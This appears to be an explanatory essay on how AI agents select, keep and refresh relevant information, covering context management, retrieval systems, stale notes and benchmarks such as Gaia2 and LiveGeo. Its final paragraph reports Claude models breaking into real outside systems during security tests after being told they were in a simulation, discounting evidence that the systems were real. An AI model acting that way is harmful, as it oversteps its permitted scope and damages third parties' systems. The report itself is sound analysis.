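The agent can start with a plain text search, which lists every line that contains a given word or phrase. A search for "delivery fee" instantly returns 60 results, but the faulty line isn't among them because its programmer wrote "freight". As with bananas and mandolins, the hard part is knowing what to look for. A language model has an advantage over R1 here because it was trained on enough code to try "shipping", "postage" and "freight" next.

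An agent also has to stop searching at some point. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) describes agents that could use up to 120 commands per turn. They tended to use them all exploring and submit nothing, so the researchers made each command's output include a running count of the commands used.

For documents in ordinary prose, the agent may use a *retrieval system*, which splits the documents into passages, represents each as a vector, and returns those whose vectors are closest to the question's vector. The system can match "delivery" with "freight", but it can miss a relevant passage that doesn't resemble the question. For example, a memo stating that orders to countries outside the EU customs union now leave from a different warehouse may explain the mistake, even though it doesn't mention Norway or fees.

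Everything the agent reads stays in its context until something removes it. In *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), the context for one coding task grew to 37,883 tokens and exceeded the model's limit of 32,768 in 6 of its 25 steps. When the context fills up, the harness deletes old results by a fixed rule or has the model replace them with a summary. Suppose the agent reads at step 12 that a program rebuilds the fee table from a spreadsheet every night, but the summary keeps only the table's location. At step 90, the agent corrects a fee in the table and its tests pass, but that night the program restores the wrong fee from the spreadsheet.

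In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Wang (2026) compared 176 settings across four models. Managing the context helped more as the window got smaller, mostly because it prevented the agent from running out of room. The most efficient method was to delete by rule first and have a model summarize afterwards, which fits Breunig's division of labor. Wang also tried keeping the deleted text where the models could retrieve it, but they rarely did, and having it available didn't make them more accurate. That they rarely retrieved the text is weak evidence that nothing important was deleted. Perhaps they seldom needed it, but an agent that has lost the remark about the spreadsheet also has no reason to look for it.

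An agent can also write notes, such as "fees are in fees.json", to a file that outlasts the context. It has to guess what a later session will need, and the notes may be out of date by then.

Finally, the agent can hand part of the job to a *sub-agent*, which has its own context window. The sub-agent might read all the tax rules and report back in three sentences, which keeps the main agent's context short. But a fact can get lost either when the main agent decides what to pass on or when the sub-agent decides what to report.

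### Who died on the *Demeter*?

At each of these steps, the agent judges a piece of text before it has seen the rest, which may affect whether that piece is relevant. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Bram Stoker's novel *Dracula*, which consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. The question is how many people Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there, and who they were.

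Dracula crosses on the ship *Demeter*, with nine people on board. The captain's log records the crew disappearing one by one, and in the last entry the captain plans to tie his hands to the wheel. A newspaper later reports an unidentified corpse "lashed to the helm". A reader needs both documents to establish that the captain died, and a third to connect the deaths to Dracula, because the crew describe only a tall, thin, pale man.

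Theologitis and colleagues built a system, R3Con, on Vervaeke's idea that an agent keeps adjusting what it treats as relevant. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads each document with the question in hand, and writes a note on what the document contributes to the answer.
2. It reads each document again, now with the notes on all the other documents, and writes a new note from scratch. It doesn't get its own earlier note on that document, which could mislead it.
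3. It chooses a structure that suits the question, here a list of deaths with the victim, the cause and the evidence, and goes back to the documents to fill it in.
4. A coding agent works out the answer from the notes and the structure.

R3Con found all 13 of Dracula's victims, while nine other systems got the deaths on the ship wrong. After R3Con's first reading, its note on the newspaper mentions a dead helmsman. After the second, the note identifies him as the captain. RAPTOR, one of the nine, summarizes the documents without reference to the question, and it dropped the crewmen's names. MemAgent reads in order and keeps a running memory. It reached the deaths before any evidence linking them to Dracula, and by the time it reached that evidence, the deaths had faded from its memory. HippoRAG2 draws a graph of who is connected with what, but the crew never name Dracula, so nothing in the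 graph linked him to the ship.

R3Con also did better on two large sets of questions about collections of real documents, such as financial reports and academic papers. Nearly all the systems used the same language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

| | CorpusQA | Loong |
|---|---|---|
| R3Con | 70.6% | 37.4% |
| Best of the nine other systems | 50.8% | 29.0% |
| R3Con without the notes | 52.6% | 24.0% |
| R3Con without the structure | 63.2% | 33.0% |

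Theologitis and colleagues also put all the CorpusQA documents in a folder and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to answer the questions. With the stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, it scored 70%, against 71% for R3Con. That difference is too small to matter, but Claude Code cost $1,625 and R3Con cost $439. On the legal cases in Loong, R3Con only tied the best other system, at 24.3%.

The notes account for most of the gain, so reading with the question in mind clearly helps. The evidence for the second reading is weaker. Theologitis and colleagues report that fewer rounds of notes lower the cost with little loss of accuracy, so revising a judgment in light of other documents may be essential for *Dracula* but not for most questions in these tests.

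R3Con also resembles R2D1 more than its results suggest, because it reads every document three times and writes a note even on those that contribute nothing. This is practical for a few hundred documents that stay the same. With 4,000 files that several people are editing, the agent would have to reread every file for each new question.

### A limit that nobody mentioned

Sometimes an agent needs a fact that isn't in the files, such as how much memory a computer has. A correct program can still fail if the computer that runs it has too little. Agrawal (2026), in *Substrate-Aware AI Agents*, asked three models for a program that adds up the distances between all pairs of 8,000 points. Storing all 64 million distances at once takes 256 million bytes, but a program that works through them in blocks needs far less memory.

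Each model wrote five programs from the task alone. It wrote another five after Agrawal added two lines to the prompt, giving a memory limit of 96 MB and a time limit of ten seconds. The table shows how many programs gave the right answer and stayed within 96 MB:

| Model | Without the limits in the prompt | With the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
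| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The models found several methods, none of which the added lines had suggested. Some programs used smaller blocks, some kept the numbers in a more compact format, and some computed each distance once instead of twice. The programs also ran faster on average.

The samples are small, unmatched, and from a single task, but a difference of 12 successes out of 15 against 1 out of 15 is unlikely to be due to chance. The models could use the fact once they had it. But a person had picked it out from everything that is true of a computer, and the models wrote each program in one go, with no chance to look anything up. The study therefore doesn't show whether an agent with a terminal would have thought to check the memory.

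In the same experiment, one of Claude's programs crashed because it used a notation introduced in version 3.10 of the Python language, and the computer had version 3.9. Nobody had thought to supply the version number. Like the torn page in the phone book, it is one of the endless conditions in the qualification problem.

### Notes that used to be true

Suppose an agent noted on Monday that the fees are in fees.json, and on Tuesday a colleague moved them to a database. On Wednesday the agent looks up "where are the fees?" and finds its note. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) describes this situation, in which the note accurately records what the agent saw and matches the question, but is now wrong. The agent can discover the error only by checking the current files. Acting on an outdated note can do more harm than answering a question with it, since the agent might, for example, send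 a payment to the wrong person.

Information can also go out of date within a single context window. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) presents a test of 40 tasks in which a file changes after the agent has read it, while the old text stays in the context. Nobody tells the agent about the change, whereas in the puzzles about boxes and cups, the story reported every move, so a model could work out the current state from the text.

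Checking every note before every action would take far too long. *ERRAND* (2026) treats the choice as a matter of probability. If q(t) is the probability that a noted fact is true at time t, then after Δ further steps without a check it is

```
q(t + Δ) = q∞ + (q(t) − q∞) e^(−κΔ)
```

q∞ is the long-run share of the time that the fact is true, and κ measures how quickly it changes. If a setting switches between two values once every 1,000 steps on average, q∞ is 0.5 and κ is 0.002. The agent's note of the setting is then 98% likely to be right 20 steps after it checks, 91% after 100 and 57% after 1,000.

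Unlike the law of inertia, this formula makes the agent's confidence in a fact fade at a rate that depends on the fact. Schubert wanted something like this for the penny and the dollar bill on the sidewalk. The bill would have a higher κ.

The agent can then work out whether a check is worth making. Suppose a check takes two actions, and acting on an outdated note wastes 50 actions. After 20 steps, the expected waste is 50 × 0.02, or one action, so the agent should trust the note. After 100 steps, it is 4.5 actions, so the agent should check. As with the value of computation, the quality of the answer depends on the accuracy of the estimates, and someone or something has to supply a κ for each kind of fact.

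An agent checks some facts just by doing its work. If it runs the shop's tests every few minutes, it will soon notice that the command for running them has changed. *ERRAND* is mainly about facts that the agent's work doesn't check. If one of these facts changes, the agent finds out only when a later task depends on it.

Another approach is to send changes to the agent as they happen. Simon Willison quotes the designer Matt Webb, who calls this "context plumbing." When an email arrives, someone edits a document, or it stops being sunny, the system updates the agent. But a shop with 4,000 files may have hundreds of edits a day. If the system sends them all, the agent has to find the one about the fees. To send only some, the system needs a way to tell which ones matter.

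### The cab that came too late

In most tests of agents, nothing changes until the agent acts, so it has unlimited time to think. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, built at Meta, in which the clock keeps running while the agent thinks. The test simulates a phone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a cab service. In one task, the user is going to view a property with a friend, Kaida, and the agent has to update the calendar if she suggests another time. In another, the agent must ask some colleagues who is ordering the cab, and order one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes.

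The best model in the original study, OpenAI's GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 42.1% of tasks overall. It completed 79.6% of tasks that involved searching for information, 40.4% of those that required adapting to changes, and 0% of those with a time limit. When Froger and colleagues paused the clock while the model was thinking, its score on the timed tasks rose to 34.4%, so it could work out what to do on about a third of them, but not soon enough. With minimal reasoning and the clock running, GPT-5 completed 5.2% of the timed tasks.

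These results are from 2025, and in June 2026 the newest entry on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* was still from September 2025. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores, but they aren't comparable with the 42.1% because they cover 128 of the scenarios in four categories. The paper focuses on sub-agents. Most systems fix a sub-agent's goal and tools when they create it, so if the situation changes, the sub-agent continues with an outdated goal. One such system, AutoAgents, scored 0% on adapting to changes with all three models tested.

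In Feng and colleagues' system, a sub-agent can pause at any point, explain what has gone wrong, and ask the main agent for a new goal or different tools. Using the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model, the system completed 55.5% of the tasks, compared with 44.5% for a single agent. It also scored higher on adapting to changes (46.9% against 37.5%), but both scored 28.1% on timed tasks.

### Nobody looks twice

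Gaia2 notifies the agent of important events. In *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to find out about them itself. It answers requests about six real cities, such as finding a restaurant that three people can all reach in time for dinner, and decides when to look things up and when to let simulated time pass. In 149 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues compared a version where nothing changes with versions where an event requires a new answer. For example, the chosen restaurant might become unavailable while another extends its opening hours. A third version adds changes unrelated to the task.

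| Model | No changes | Relevant changes | Relevant and unrelated changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.2% | 14.1% | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21.5% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Average of nine models | 19.1% | 5.7% | 4.0% |

The tasks are hard even when nothing changes, and stronger models have come out since, so the drop in scores is more informative than the scores themselves. To find its cause, Zhou and colleagues gave the three models in the table a list of all the relevant changes. Their average fell from 21.9% without changes to 16.3% with the list. It fell to 7.2% when the models had to discover the same changes themselves, and to 5.4% when unrelated changes were added. Working out what the changes meant for the plan therefore accounted for 5.6 points of the drop, discovering them for 9.1, and having to ignore unrelated changes, the difficulty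 that the distractor tests measure, for only 1.8.

Depending on the model, the agents made between 72% and 95% of their look-ups in the first third of the available time. When a relevant change occurred, the agents in only about a fifth of the runs still going then looked up the place or rule it affected. Even in the runs with the most look-ups, the agents saw, on average, fewer than 30% of the relevant changes, because they were checking the wrong things.

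Among the few runs in which the agent saw every relevant change, only 43% ended with a correct decision. In more than a third, the agent correctly reported the changes but then gave an answer that no longer worked, which is the same kind of mistake R1 made with the bomb.

Agents also tend to assume that their own actions have worked. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on 24 office, household and technical tasks. In 12 of them, the agent had to change something, such as a booking, and its first attempt returned an unclear reply. Agents completed 67 of 180 runs when the change had gone through and 14 when it hadn't, compared with 70 when the reply was clear. In about three quarters of the runs with an unclear reply, the agent neither managed to check the result nor successfully tried again.

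Once a reply is unclear, a quick check is worth far more than it costs, and most of these agents didn't make one.

Zhu and colleagues also tried correcting a piece of information partway through each task, giving the agent the correction directly so that it didn't have to discover it. Compared with runs that had the right information from the start, 52 of 360 outcomes changed from success to failure, and 20 changed from failure to success. Each agent tried each version only once, so some of these changes are due to chance, but the imbalance suggests that old information continues to harm performance even after a correction.

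### Days of work and missed findings

Agents still complete long tasks. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Agents couldn't do this if they regularly lost facts they needed and never recovered them.

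One likely reason for the difference is that METR's 27-hour tasks have checkable answers. In the online shop, the agent can place a test order from Norway. If the fee is still wrong, the agent has missed something and can use the error to guide another search. It doesn't have to select the right information the first time. Dennett suspected that people manage in much the same way.

Other tasks produce no error message when an agent misses something relevant. For example, a report can leave out the most important result even if every sentence in it is accurate. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also from November 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled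 to pick out the key findings.

Agents can also give too little weight to evidence they already have. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes security tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems after testers told them they were in a simulation. The models had come across evidence that their surroundings were real, but discounted it.
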